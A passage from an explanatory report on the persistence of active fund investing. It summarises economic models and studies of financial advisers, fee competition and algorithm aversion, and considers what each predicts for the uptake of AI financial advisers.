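Over those twenty years, the active share fell by about 51 points, against a projected 24. In June 2026 active funds held about 36% of the money in US stock funds, according to the Investment Company Institute. The comparison is rough because the Institute includes exchange-traded funds, while Pastor and Stambaugh used data on mutual funds. They had assumed that indexing was already a mature and familiar product by 2006, but exchange-traded funds, retirement plan defaults and the decline of commissions then changed how people bought index funds. Slow learning may explain why investors stayed in active funds before 2006,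 but the money moved too quickly afterward for that to be the reason.

The model also requires investors to reason about how other people's withdrawals will affect future returns. Few savers do this, and Pastor told Chicago Booth Review that "of course, investors are not perfectly rational". He was arguing that even perfectly rational investors would have kept a lot of money in active funds.

If this explanation is right, an AI adviser whose advantage shows up only in returns would gain clients only slowly, over decades, however good it was. Human managers would become harder to displace as their numbers fell, since those who remained would face less competition for bargains. AI that made every manager more skilled might not improve clients' returns. Pastor and colleagues found that active managers had become more skilled over time, but the industry grew as they did, and that growth kept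 the extra skill from improving returns.

### Trust that makes risk bearable

Nicola Gennaioli, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny model investors who would not buy an index fund on their own, unlike those in the models of Berk and Green and of Pastor and Stambaugh. These people know little about finance, find the stock market frightening, and would leave their savings in the bank without help. They hire a manager for the same reason that patients see a doctor. Even a manager with no special talent for beating the market can make clients feel able to take a risk that pays off on average.

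In the model of Gennaioli and colleagues, each investor divides their wealth between a safe asset and a risky one that is expected to return *R* more. Only a manager can buy the risky asset for them. There are two managers, and each investor trusts one more than the other. Trust works by reducing how much the investor minds risk. If *k* is the investor's anxiety with a given manager, *f* the manager's yearly fee and *V* the variance of returns, a measure of how widely they swing, the investor puts this share of their wealth into the risky asset:

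(*R* − *f*) / (*k* × *V*)

Suppose the risky asset is a broad stock portfolio that returns 6 points more than the bank, with a variance of 0.04, which corresponds to typical yearly swings of 20%. A client has an anxiety of 2 with the trusted manager, who charges 1%, and invests 0.05 / (2 × 0.04), or 62.5% of their money. With the other manager, the client's anxiety is 2.5, and at the same fee they would invest only 50%. To win this client, the less trusted manager would have to cut the fee to about 0.4%, even though both managers would buy the same portfolio.

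Both managers know this when they set their fees, so competition does not push fees down to cost. In equilibrium, when neither manager can gain by changing the fee, both charge

*f* = (*θ* / (1 + *θ*)) × *R* / 2

where *θ* (theta) measures how much investors differ in their trust of the two managers. If everyone trusts both equally, *θ* is 0 and so is the fee. At the maximum, *θ* = 1, the fee is a quarter of the extra return. With *R* at 6%, that is 1.5% a year, and *θ* = 0.5 gives the 1% in the example. Overall anxiety does not appear in the formula. A nervous public invests less but pays the same rate, because what matters is how much worse a client would feel with the other manager.

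The client's net alpha is minus 1%, which resembles the record of active funds. But after a $625 fee, the client expects to earn $3,125 a year more than the bank would pay. An index fund would earn more, but this client is too anxious to buy one alone. Gennaioli and colleagues count the relief from anxiety as a real benefit. They acknowledge that the trust may be misplaced, but argue that even then the client may be better off in the market than out of it.

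The formula also explains why funds in riskier markets charge more. The fee is a share of the expected return, so a manager earns more from stocks than from safe bonds, even with no extra skill.

If investors overestimate the return on a fashionable asset, managers charge a share of that inflated estimate. Suppose clients expect technology stocks to beat bank deposits by 9 percentage points when the true figure is 4, and *θ* is 0.5. The manager can charge 1.5% instead of about 0.7%, and the clients invest more than twice as much as they would if they knew the true figure. The manager's revenue from technology stocks is then about five times as high, and a manager who corrected the clients' mistake would give up most of it. Gennaioli and colleagues call this pandering, and offer it as a reason fund companies sell so many specialized funds.

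Concern for reputation discourages pandering, since a manager who avoids overpriced assets will look skilled later. Gennaioli and colleagues extended the model to include this effect. When clients trust both managers equally, there is no equilibrium in which both pander. When clients would never leave their own manager, both managers pander if they care enough about current income or if returns are too noisy to reveal skill. Client loyalty therefore weakens a manager's reason to give unpopular advice.

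The 2008 financial crisis tested whether people need a manager to hold stocks. In *Losing Trust in Money Doctors*, Weber and Dorn studied 40,000 clients of a large German bank and households that took part in a US government survey in both 2007 and 2009. Other things equal, investors who had put all of their stock market money with fund managers were almost twice as likely to leave the stock market during the crisis as investors who picked their own shares. American households that had relied on financial advisers before the crisis and stopped afterward were especially likely to leave.

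An earlier version of the study followed the German clients from January 2007 to October 2011. According to a summary by the investment firm Alpha Architect (2016), clients who sold all their stock holdings had started with an average of 65% of those holdings in active funds, compared with 47% for clients who stayed. The typical client who left had started with 100% in active funds.

The pattern fits people who could bear the risk only while they believed somebody competent was in charge. It is less clear that the loss of trust caused the sales, because people choose whether to delegate. Those who pick their own stocks may be more interested in the market or more reluctant to sell at a loss. Weber and Dorn adjusted for differences between the groups but could not assign people to managers at random.

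The result also contradicts the assumption in Gennaioli and colleagues' model that trust is permanent and independent of returns, since many of these clients apparently lost trust when the market fell. An extended model would have to allow for that loss.

A larger weakness is that nobody can observe *θ*. A high fee implies varied trust and a low fee implies uniform trust, so the formula can fit almost any fee after the fact. The model also fits poorly with the rise of index funds. It treats even an index fund as something that clients need help to buy, but millions of people now buy one online for almost nothing. Gennaioli and colleagues could plausibly reply that some investors never needed help and that managers compete only for the anxious ones, but the theory would then cover less of the market. Shleifer and Vishny co-founded an investment firm, and Vishny still held a stake in it when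 the article appeared.

Under the model, an AI adviser would have to perform well enough to outweigh the comfort of a familiar person. Suppose a client pays a trusted manager 1% and earns 5 points a year more than the bank after fees. If an AI adviser makes this client twice as anxious, it has to beat the bank by about 7.1 points after fees for the client to choose it, which is 2.1 points a year more than the manager. The client also has to expect that advantage beforehand. Few advisers of any kind can offer an advantage that large, and returns are so noisy that it is nearly impossible to demonstrate one.

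People who do not yet invest may be easier for AI advisers to win over. For someone with all their savings in the bank, an AI adviser only has to be reassuring enough to get them started, which it can do without outperforming anyone. Hybrid advice could also succeed, because clients would still have a person to trust. Whether a person or a program gives the advice, the incentive to pander would remain, because a company that earns more when customers invest more in whatever excites them has no financial reason to discourage them.

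### The cost of finding a better fund

Skill and noisy returns cannot explain why people overpay for an index fund, because funds that track the same index hold nearly the same shares. *Product Differentiation, Search Costs, and Competition in the Mutual Fund Industry* (Hortaçsu and Syverson, 2003) studies S&P 500 index funds for this reason. In 2000 there were 85 of them, counting each share class separately, and their returns before fees were almost identical. The cheapest charged 0.095% a year and the most expensive 2.68%, including sales charges spread over several years. On $10,000, that is $9.50 versus $268 a year.

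Investors put substantial money into even the most expensive funds. The fund with the highest fee held 1.1% of all the money in these funds, compared with 1.4% for the one with the lowest fee. Competition did not seem to lower fees either. The number of funds had more than quintupled since 1992, yet the average fee rose, and money shifted toward the more expensive funds, many of them new.

Ali Hortaçsu and Chad Syverson, economists at the University of Chicago, explained this with two assumptions. Investors must spend time and effort learning about each additional fund, and they care about features other than the portfolio, such as a fund's age or how many other funds its company offers.

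The cost of searching can keep expensive funds in business. Suppose three funds are identical except for their fees, which are $10, $50 and $150 a year on a $10,000 investment, and an investor comes across them at random. Looking at one more fund would save an average of $80 for someone who has found the $150 fund, but only about $13 for someone who has found the $50 fund. An investor who would pay $100 to avoid another search buys the first fund they see. An investor who would pay $20 rejects the $150 fund but accepts the $50 one. The $150 fund therefore still sells to investors who strongly dislike searching and happen to see it first.

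The savings grow with the amount invested, so an investor with $1 million gains a hundred times as much from the same search as one with $10,000. This may be another reason pension funds moved to index funds long before households did.

Hortaçsu and Syverson estimated that fairly small search costs could produce the fees and market shares they observed. During the late 1990s, these costs fell for most investors but rose for the quarter with the highest costs. Hortaçsu and Syverson attribute the rise to beginners. By 2001, 52% of American households owned mutual funds, and many of the newcomers knew little about them. Their purchases probably drove the shift toward expensive funds. Hortaçsu and Syverson also found that charges that made it costly to leave a fund tended to increase its market share.

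These estimates are indirect. Hortaçsu and Syverson had data on prices and market shares but not on how individual investors searched, so "search costs" may include the effects of habit, persuasive salespeople or indifference. The estimates also cover only the choice among index funds, and investors may stay with active funds for other reasons. However, Hortaçsu and Syverson did check the wider fund market. In more than 83,000 yearly records of fund returns from 1993 to 2001, expensive funds earned no more before fees than cheap funds of the same type.

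AI could make a difference soonest by lowering search costs. A chatbot can list the funds that track an index, with their fees, in a few seconds. Users can check the list against published expense ratios, so they do not need to trust the chatbot much or see a long record of success. If search costs are the main reason people overpay, easy access to accurate answers should lead them to move money out of expensive index funds fairly quickly, at least where they can switch without a tax bill or an exit charge.

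But people would also have to choose among AI advisers, and may find that no easier than choosing among funds. In the 1990s, the arrival of many new sellers and inexperienced buyers raised the average price of nearly identical products. If AI advice attracts millions of first-time investors, those who know the least could again end up with the most expensive version. An AI adviser also saves no effort for people who never ask it for help, such as a saver who has not looked at a retirement account in ten years.

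### What each theory predicts for a better AI adviser

The predictions depend on whether the AI adviser outperforms by picking better investments or by finding cheaper funds.

| Explanation | If the AI adviser picks better investments | If the AI adviser finds cheaper funds |
|---|---|---|
| Money follows skill | People adopt it quickly, and their money uses up the advantage. Any lasting gain goes to the seller as fees. | Almost everyone adopts it quickly. |
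| Slow learning | Uptake takes decades, and human managers keep a large share of the money. | Uptake is faster, because clients do not have to infer the saving from returns. |
| Trust | Clients stay with a trusted person unless the advantage is large. The AI gains most among people who do not yet invest. | A lower fee wins over clients who are nearly as comfortable with the AI, and the most loyal clients stay where they are. |
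| Search costs | Uptake is slow, because clients cannot easily compare the results of rival systems. | People who ask switch quickly. Beginners may still choose an expensive AI adviser, and people who never ask do not change. |

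## Field studies of financial advisers and their clients

Many people who own lagging funds had help choosing them. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) reports that 56% of American households used a financial adviser in 2010. *How to Make the Market for Financial Advice Work* (Hackethal and Inderst, 2012) cites a large European survey of people who had recently bought investments. Nearly 80% had bought them face to face, and almost 60% said an adviser had directly influenced their choice. Researchers have sent people undercover to advisers and analyzed bank and brokerage records to study what such clients get.

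### What advisers recommend

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, trained people to pose as clients with invented portfolios and sent them to financial advisers. Some portfolios contained a mistake that suited the adviser's financial interests, such as chasing funds with high recent returns. Others held company stock or index funds with very low fees, which ran against those interests. Because the researchers designed the portfolios, they knew which ones needed correcting.

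The advisers generally did not correct their clients' mistakes, and often reinforced those that were profitable for the advisers. They encouraged clients to chase returns, and recommended active funds with higher fees even to clients who already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio of index funds.

These were first meetings, and Hackethal and Inderst suggest that advisers did not want to risk contradicting a potential customer. Advisers may be franker with established clients. But people often decide whether to hire an adviser at the first meeting, so an adviser who corrects them then may never get to advise them again.

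Clients act on what advisers tell them. *Trading on Advice* (Hackethal, Inderst and Meyer, 2010) found that clients of a large German bank who said they relied heavily on their advisers had over 20% higher trading turnover than other clients, after adjusting for portfolio value, education and other traits. Those who relied heavily also brought the bank more revenue. The clients who knew least about finance relied on advisers most. Many clients seem not to suspect a conflict of interest. In the European survey, more than half of the buyers believed that advisers, or the staff of the company selling the product, gave fully independent advice.

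### Brokers' pay and advisers' beliefs

Susan Christoffersen, Richard Evans and David Musto studied how payments to brokers affected American mutual funds from 1993 to 2009, using the funds' regulatory filings. According to their abstract, reproduced on the website The Evidence-Based Investor, these payments significantly affected how much money a fund attracted, and the effects were larger when the broker was independent of the fund company. Funds that shared more of the sales charge with brokers tended to perform poorly afterward, but other payments to brokers did not predict poor performance.

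How a fund is sold also matters for the active fund puzzle. Del Guercio and Reuter (2014), in *Mutual Fund Performance and the Incentive to Generate Alpha*, compared active funds with index funds separately for each sales channel. Among funds that investors bought directly, they found no evidence that active funds lagged index funds, but active funds sold through brokers lagged significantly.

Del Guercio and Reuter argue that direct buyers move their money toward funds with good risk-adjusted returns, which gives those funds a reason to spend more on active management. Broker-sold funds have less to gain from performing well. Much of the active fund puzzle may therefore come from how funds are sold, and people who choose for themselves may respond to performance about as Berk and Green assumed. But brokers do not necessarily make their clients inattentive, because inattentive people may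 be more likely to use a broker. Either way, an AI adviser with a better record would probably win over direct buyers first.

Pay cannot be the whole explanation for poor recommendations, because many advisers follow their own advice. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, compared the personal investments of Canadian advisers with those of their clients. The sample covered 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients of two large Canadian firms from 1999 to 2013, according to CXO Advisory's *Ask for Advisor's Personal Investing Performance?*

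These advisers traded often, chased returns, diversified too little and preferred expensive active funds in their own accounts, just as their clients did. Both groups had a net alpha of about minus 3% a year. The advisers kept investing this way after they left the industry, when they no longer had clients to persuade. This suggests that they believed in their advice, since an adviser who knowingly sold bad funds for the commission would presumably own something better.

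Before fees, the clients' alpha was 0.14% and the advisers' was minus 0.68%. The clients' losses therefore came almost entirely from costs, and the advisers were, if anything, worse than their clients at choosing investments. Banning commissions would not have changed what these advisers believed. Their sincerity may also have helped them keep clients, who could not easily tell whether an honest adviser was right.

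### How clients respond to fraud and misconduct

In December 2008, Bernard Madoff's son turned him in for running a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with money from later ones. Madoff was a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange, and his firm was a registered investment adviser, the same legal category as thousands of honest firms.

Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2018) used the Madoff scandal in *Trust Busting* to measure what happens when people lose trust in advisers who have done nothing wrong. They identified 10,276 victims from court documents and mapped where they lived. They then compared advisers and banks in areas with many victims to those in areas with few, before and after the fraud came to light.

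In the hardest-hit areas, people withdrew money from other advisers and deposited more in banks. Advisers whose clients lived in places with one standard deviation more victims per person lost an extra 4.9% of the money they managed. Advisers with clients in affected areas were over 40% more likely to close than other advisers. Bank branches in ZIP codes with more victims took in about 4% more deposits.

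Gurun and colleagues estimate that the scandal caused investors to withdraw $363 billion nationwide. The direct victims' losses could explain less than 5% of that. The money had not returned four years later. Among the advisers who disclosed their stock holdings, exposure to the scandal had no effect on risk or returns around that time, so clients do not seem to have left because of poor performance.

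Madoff's fraud came to light during the financial crisis, and he had targeted older, wealthy Jewish investors, who might have reacted more cautiously than others to any crisis. Gurun and colleagues adjusted for local house prices, compared areas with similar wealth, age and religious makeup, and checked that the gap between areas appeared only after the fraud was exposed. Withdrawals were largest in areas with large Jewish populations, and the effect on bank deposits faded within about ten miles of a branch. Both patterns suggest that distrust spread mainly through people who knew each other.

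Clients withdrew less money from advisers who also offered financial planning. Gurun and colleagues take this as support for Gennaioli and colleagues' theory that reassurance is part of what clients pay for. But withdrawals were largest from the firms most like Madoff's, which pooled clients' money and did no planning. Clients may simply have thought planners were less likely to be running a similar fraud. If people see AI advisers as similar to one another, a scandal at one company could drive clients away from the others too.

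Clients seem to react much less to misconduct that gets no headlines. Egan and colleagues built a database of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015, using disciplinary records that anyone can look up online. Seven percent of the advisers had a record of misconduct, and the share was over 15% at some of the largest firms. About a third of those with a record were repeat offenders, and past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

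About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year, so roughly seven in ten were still in the industry a year later. The firms that hired them tended to have more past misconduct. The problem was worst at firms that served the general public, and in counties with less education, more elderly people and higher incomes. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialize in customers who do not check advisers' records. According to PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*, unsophisticated investors do not know that these records exist.

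People left honest advisers after a fraud that their neighbors were talking about, and others hired advisers despite warning signs in those advisers' records. Published performance data may have similarly little effect on the choice of an AI adviser if most customers never look it up.

### Free, unbiased advice that few clients followed

If conflicts of interest were the main problem, clients should welcome unbiased advice. Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues (2012) tested this with one of Germany's largest brokerages in *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* In 2009 the brokerage offered advice for the first time, to about 8,000 randomly chosen active customers. It messaged each one through their account and telephoned those who did not reply.

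The recommendations came from a commercial portfolio optimizer, a program that looks for the mix of investments with the best expected return for a given level of risk. Customers received results tailored to their wealth, risk tolerance and time horizon, both in writing and in conversation with an adviser. The advice was free for about six months, and the adviser earned nothing by encouraging trades.

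In earlier years, these customers had trailed the market by about 6% a year after adjusting for risk, according to the researchers' article in the university magazine Forschung Frankfurt (2011). On average, the program advised them to cut individual shares from 53% of their portfolios to 27%, and to raise funds, including index ETFs, from 30% to 67%. Through March 2010, the recommended portfolios returned 24.8%, compared with 21.2% for the clients' previous portfolios, according to LeCompte, in *Impact of Free, Unbiased Investing Advice*. Both returns were high because stock markets were recovering from the crash. The recommended portfolios were also less risky, with a standard deviation of 9.6% compared with 15.0%.

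Few clients made use of the advice.

| Stage | Clients | Share of those who got the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Received the offer | 8,195 | 100% |
| Accepted it | 385 | 4.7% |
| Carried out at least some of the advice | about 220 | 2.7% |
| Carried out all of it | 0 | 0% |

The first two counts are LeCompte's, and the third comes from a presentation by Hackethal and Inderst (2015). On average, the clients who accepted carried out less than 20% of the recommendations. If the program had advised all 8,195 clients and those who declined had ignored the advice, clients would have carried out less than 1% of it. *Good Financial Advice* (2011), the researchers' report, shows that more than a third of the clients who accepted acted against the advice, by buying securities the program had not recommended or selling ones they had been advised to keep.

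The clients who accepted the offer of advice were more likely to be male, older, wealthier and financially sophisticated, and had been with the brokerage longer. Those with the worst past results were less likely to accept, though they stood to gain the most. Among the clients who accepted, those with smaller portfolios were more likely to act on the advice.

Following the advice in full meant replacing about 75% of a portfolio, which may have seemed like too much work. However, these clients had been replacing about 70% of their portfolios every year, so they were willing to trade, but mostly on their own ideas. LeCompte adds that the offer came just after investors had suffered large losses, when their confidence in brokers may have been unusually low.

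Many clients probably did not know how badly they were doing. Hackethal and Inderst report that most German banks and brokerages did not tell clients their past returns or risk. They cite an eight-year study of about 20,000 self-directed investors, who learned to save on fees by trading less but did not learn to diversify. They suggest that trading costs are easier to notice than the risk of a badly diversified portfolio. So when an adviser's main benefit is lower risk, most clients cannot see that they lack it.

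The experiment does not show that people distrust computers, because no group received the same advice from a human. The clients had also chosen a brokerage where they made their own decisions, so they may be more independent than most savers. They also had to place the trades themselves. If the program had traded for them, it would have carried out every recommendation, but this would not have helped the 95% who turned the offer down.

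The researchers compare their clients to patients who ignore their doctors, and *Forschung Frankfurt* reports that fewer than 25% of patients follow medical advice. That figure appears to be backward, because a review of fifty years of research by the psychologist Robin DiMatteo, which the article lists in its references, found that about 25% of patients did *not* follow medical advice. By that measure, patients follow advice much more often than these investors did.

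Clients may follow advice more readily when the way they pay for it makes the adviser's motives clear. Meyer, Uhr and colleagues (2023) studied 699 clients of a German brokerage who switched to a flat fee for mutual funds, charged as a set percentage of their portfolio. They then sought and followed more advice. In an earlier version of the paper, Meyer, Loos and colleagues suggest that the flat fee increased clients' trust in their advisers. But only 1.26% of clients chose it, and those who did may already have been planning to use more advice.

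### What clients gain besides returns

Advisers may still be worth their cost if they prevent mistakes or persuade people to invest at all. The evidence on mistakes is mixed. Karabulut (2010) found that financial advice was lacking in some measurable respects, but that advisers reduced poor diversification, excessive trading and the habit of holding mostly domestic shares. *The Impact of Financial Advice on Trade Performance and Behavioral Biases* (Hoechle, Ruenzi and colleagues, 2017) studied clients of a large Swiss bank. Advisers there reduced some of the clients' biases but hurt the performance of their stock trades, and the reduction in biases did not make up for the worse performance.

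Investors without advice make costly mistakes too, even with good products. Hackethal and Inderst describe a study of investors who replaced single stocks and active funds with index funds and ETFs. They benefited from better diversification but lost the whole gain by trying to time the market. An adviser who had talked them out of trading would have helped them even without picking any investments.

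Clients who invest without an adviser may also take more risk than they intend. Hackethal and Inderst studied about 14,000 self-directed clients of a German online brokerage in 2007 and 2008. Those who had said they wanted very little risk took about as much as those who had said they could tolerate a lot. In a separate survey by Hackethal and Inderst, the top criterion for choosing an adviser was a proven ability to keep a portfolio at the level of risk the client wanted. An automated adviser could do this fairly easily, and clients could soon check whether it had.

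Trust in financial advice seems to encourage people to invest. In a European survey that Hackethal and Inderst cite, less educated households were more willing to hold risky assets if they trusted financial advice, while trust mattered much less among educated households. *Financial literacy and the demand for financial advice* reports that investors who know little about finance are less likely to consult an adviser and more likely to hand over the whole decision or own no risky assets. Most such people would therefore be more likely to use an AI adviser that manages their money than one that only answers questions.

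It is harder to tell whether advisers help people save more. Older, wealthier and better-educated people are more likely to seek advice, so a simple comparison would count money that clients already had as an effect of the advice. Comparisons of how calmly clients behave in a crash, such as Weber and Dorn's, have the same problem.

The value of getting someone to invest depends on what they would otherwise have done. Suppose stocks return 8% a year and a bank account pays 2%, and an adviser's clients lag the market by 3 percentage points, like the Canadian ones. After twenty years, $100,000 becomes

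- about $149,000 in the bank
- about $265,000 with the adviser
- about $458,000 in an index fund that charges 0.1%

A client who would otherwise have stayed in the bank ends up with about $116,000 more by using the adviser, while one who would have bought the index fund ends up with about $193,000 less. Researchers can rarely tell these two kinds of client apart. Gurun and colleagues estimate that at least 27% of the money withdrawn from advisers after the Madoff fraud went into bank deposits, which gives a rough idea of how much of that money would have been in the bank without an adviser.

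## Experiments on choosing the better fund or the better forecaster

Clients of the German brokerage may have turned down better portfolios because they did not know how much better those portfolios were. Experimenters can rule that out by offering people a better and a worse option, with money at stake, and recording which one they choose.

### Near-identical funds at different prices

In *Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?*, Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2010) asked 730 people to divide a hypothetical $10,000 among four real S&P 500 index funds. The participants were 391 Harvard staff members, 252 business students at Wharton and 87 college students, most of them at Harvard. All of them received the funds' prospectuses. One student, drawn at random, won any gain on their portfolio over the next year, and every staff member received any gain over one month. For a staff member, switching from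 the most expensive fund to the cheapest was worth $94.

The funds held almost the same shares, and participants received none of the fund companies' other services. The expensive funds were therefore close to dominated products, which leave the buyer worse off than an available alternative in every possible outcome. Holding $10,000 in the students' funds for a year cost between $309 and $589, mostly in sales charges. The best choice was to put everything in the cheapest fund.

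Choi and colleagues deliberately picked funds whose past returns made the more expensive ones look better. The funds all tracked the same index, but their average returns since opening differed because they had opened on different dates. The cheapest fund offered to students reported 1.3% a year and one of the expensive ones reported 5.9%, only because the expensive one had opened when share prices were lower.

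Some randomly chosen participants also received a one-page sheet that listed each fund's fees and their cost in dollars. The table gives the share of each group that put all its money in the cheapest fund, and how much more than the minimum the average participant paid in fees.

| Group | All in cheapest fund, prospectuses only | All in cheapest fund, with fee sheet | Overpayment, prospectuses only | Overpayment, with fee sheet |
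|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard staff | 3% | 9% | $201 | $177 |
| Wharton students | 6% | 19% | $112 | $57 |
| College students | 0% | 10% | $122 | $101 |

Without the fee sheet, the staff paid slightly more than if they had chosen at random. The fee sheet halved the Wharton students' overpayment, but it helped the other groups much less, and the college students' improvement could be due to chance. The share of perfect choices understates how well the students chose, because their second-cheapest fund cost only $11 more than the cheapest. Wharton students put 80% of their money in the two cheapest funds with the fee sheet and 59% without it.

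Hortaçsu and Syverson had attributed the purchase of expensive index funds mainly to the effort of finding cheaper ones. The fee sheet removed nearly all of that effort, yet at least 81% of each group failed to minimize fees. Staff and college students said they paid most attention to returns over the past year and since the fund opened. Fees ranked fifth for staff and eighth for college students. A different sheet, which highlighted returns since opening, led college students to pay $55 more than those who saw only the prospectuses. A page explaining what an S&P 500 index fund is lowered the staff's fees by only $15, a difference that may also be due to chance. However, the page did not tell readers outright to buy the cheapest fund.

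These participants were better educated than most investors, and the students reported SAT scores around the 98th percentile or higher, so the public would probably have done no better at the time. However, the sessions took place in 2005 and 2007, when index funds were less familiar than they are now. The people who overpaid most were less confident in their choices and more likely to say that professional advice would change those choices. An adviser who told them which fund to buy might therefore have helped them more than a list of fees did.

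### Advice for and against index funds

*Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs* (Schoar and Sun, 2025) reports a 2012 experiment on how much such advice influences people. In it, 521 people in the Boston area watched a four-to-six-minute video of an actor playing a financial adviser. In one version, the adviser recommended cheap, diversified index funds. In the other, the adviser argued that research could identify promising stocks and the right time to buy them, and recommended funds whose managers had good records. Real advisers helped write both scripts.

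Participants first ranked seven elements of an investment strategy, such as diversification and timing the market, which showed whether they leaned toward active or passive investing. The researchers then assigned the videos at random. At the end, each participant chose one of six portfolios and had a chance to win $3,000 invested in it. Each active portfolio had a passive counterpart with about the same risk and the same past return after fees, so choosing an index fund brought no obvious advantage. The experiment therefore measures how persuasive advice is, and provides little evidence on whether people can recognize a better product.

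| Earlier leaning | Chose an index fund after the active video | Chose an index fund after the passive video |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 25% | 81% |
| Passive | 49% | 94% |

Watching the passive video instead of the active one raised the share of people who picked an index fund by 56 percentage points among those who leaned toward active investing and by 45 points among those who leaned toward passive investing. About half of the change in advice therefore carried through to choices. Participants' earlier views made less difference, 24 points after the active video and 13 after the passive one. People rated advice lower when it contradicted their views, but many still followed it.

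Knowledge of finance affected which advice people accepted. Schoar and Sun scored beliefs from −4 (strongly active) to +4 (strongly passive) and compared people who heard advice against their leaning. Those who did well on a financial knowledge test moved 2.8 points toward passive investing after the passive video, but only 0.85 points toward active investing after the active one. Those who did badly moved 3.3 points toward passive investing and 2.3 toward active. People who know little about finance may thus accept a good AI adviser readily and a bad one almost as readily.

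Participants also moved further toward the recommended strategy when the actor mentioned a flat fee (about 1.7 points) than when the actor mentioned a commission (0.94 points). The difference was larger among people with less financial knowledge, who may look at an adviser's motives because they find the advice itself hard to judge. Similarly, the German brokerage clients took more advice after switching to a flat fee.

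Participants in Boston followed advice far more often than the brokerage's clients did, probably because they had already agreed to hear it, only had to pick a portfolio on a screen, and had nothing to sell first. Schoar and Sun suggest that people with little financial knowledge may fail to seek advice because they are unaware of it rather than because they resist it. The researchers measured beliefs within minutes of the video, so its effect may have faded later.

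Participants who leaned toward passive investing agreed strongly with the passive video, but they were no more willing to return to that adviser with their own money. Advisers who recommend index funds may therefore persuade clients without gaining much business, which helps explain why the advisers in Mullainathan and colleagues' study seldom recommended them.

### Losing confidence after a mistake

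Choosing a forecaster is harder than choosing an index fund because every forecaster is sometimes wrong. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied what people do after seeing a forecaster's mistakes. Their title gave a name to the habit of choosing a human over an algorithm that performs as well or better. They defined "algorithm" as any evidence-based forecasting formula, and used simple statistical models.

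In three of the five studies, participants predicted how well business school applicants had later done, using data such as test scores and work experience. In the other two, they predicted where each American state ranked in number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from similar data. Four of the studies randomly assigned participants to see the results of the model's practice forecasts, human forecasts, both, or neither. Participants then chose whether the model or the human would make the forecasts that determined their bonus.

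The model's forecasts were more accurate than the human ones in every study. Human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error in the business school task and 90% to 97% more in the airline task. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model outperform the human forecasts. Yet the 741 chose the model less often than people who had not seen it perform. When Dietvorst and colleagues looked only at participants who had seen the model do better, the difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies.

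Seeing the model's and the human's forecasts lowered people's confidence in the model but mostly not in the human. In the first study, people who saw no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.63 for people who saw both sets. Confidence in their own forecasts was about 2.7 in both groups. Many participants who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

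Some of the lost confidence in the model was a reasonable correction. In the largest study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. After seeing it perform, participants still expected about 15. They also lowered their expectations of themselves, from about 17 states to 8, though they actually got about 2 right. But their confidence in their own forecasts hardly changed, so they lost more confidence in the model over its smaller errors than in themselves over their larger ones.

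Part of the reason may be that people expect humans to improve. Participants rated the model better at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes, and humans better at learning from mistakes and getting better with practice. That was a fair view of a fixed formula in 2015, but it is less accurate for current AI systems, which developers often retrain and replace.

Dietvorst and colleagues did not test whether people would abandon an algorithm many times more accurate than a human. They considered this a minor limitation because algorithms then rarely had such a large lead. It matters more now that AI systems have improved so much.

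The participants learned the right answer after each practice forecast and could compare errors directly, whereas an investor sees only noisy returns. At the level of noise in Berk and Green's simulations, an AI stock picker with a true advantage of one percentage point a year would trail its benchmark in about 46 years out of 100. If visible mistakes drive people away, investors would have many occasions to leave such an AI. An AI adviser that recommends the cheapest of several similar funds has fewer chances to be visibly wrong.

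### Letting people adjust the forecast

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), a later paper by the same researchers, found that people were more likely to use a model if they could change its forecasts within limits. In the first experiment, participants predicted students' percentile rank on a math test and chose between their own forecasts and the model's. Some had to use the model's exact forecasts if they chose it. Others could change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and a third group could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts completely.

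| Experiment | Chose the model when they could not change it | Chose the model when they could make limited changes |
|---|---|---|
| Math scores, 288 people in a laboratory | 32% | 73–76% |
| Airline passengers, 1,040 people online | 47% | 75–77% |
| Math scores, 816 people online | 47% | 68–71% |

The size of the permitted change had little effect on how many people chose the model. In the third experiment, 71% chose it when they could adjust its forecasts by 10 percentiles, 71% when they could adjust by 5, and 68% when they could adjust by 2. Two percentiles is a small change for a model that the researchers had described as off by 17.5 percentiles on average. People who could move a forecast by 10 percentiles moved it by only 5 on average.

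Limited control generally made the forecasts more accurate, because more people used the model and few strayed far from it. The exception was the airline experiment, where people who could overrule ten forecasts by any amount did no better than people who had no control, partly because some made large changes. Limiting the size of each change seems safer than limiting the number of changes.

These participants had to decide before they saw the model perform. A fourth experiment examined what happened afterward. People who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied, did not lose confidence in the model after it erred, and were more willing to keep using it. Those who could make only limited adjustments also forecast better over time than those who could adjust without limit.

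An AI adviser could apply this by letting clients adjust the share of their money in stocks by a few percentage points. Robinhood by default asks customers to approve each trade, which gives them much more control. That may attract users who would not delegate outright, but it also lets them reject the trades that would have helped most. The evidence for either design is indirect, because participants were forecasting for bonuses of at most a few dollars and could not lose savings.

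### The same advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked a different question: whether people use a piece of advice more or less when they believe that an algorithm produced it. They gave everyone identical numbers and changed only the label. They then measured the weight each person gave the advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

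A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that the person adopted it completely.

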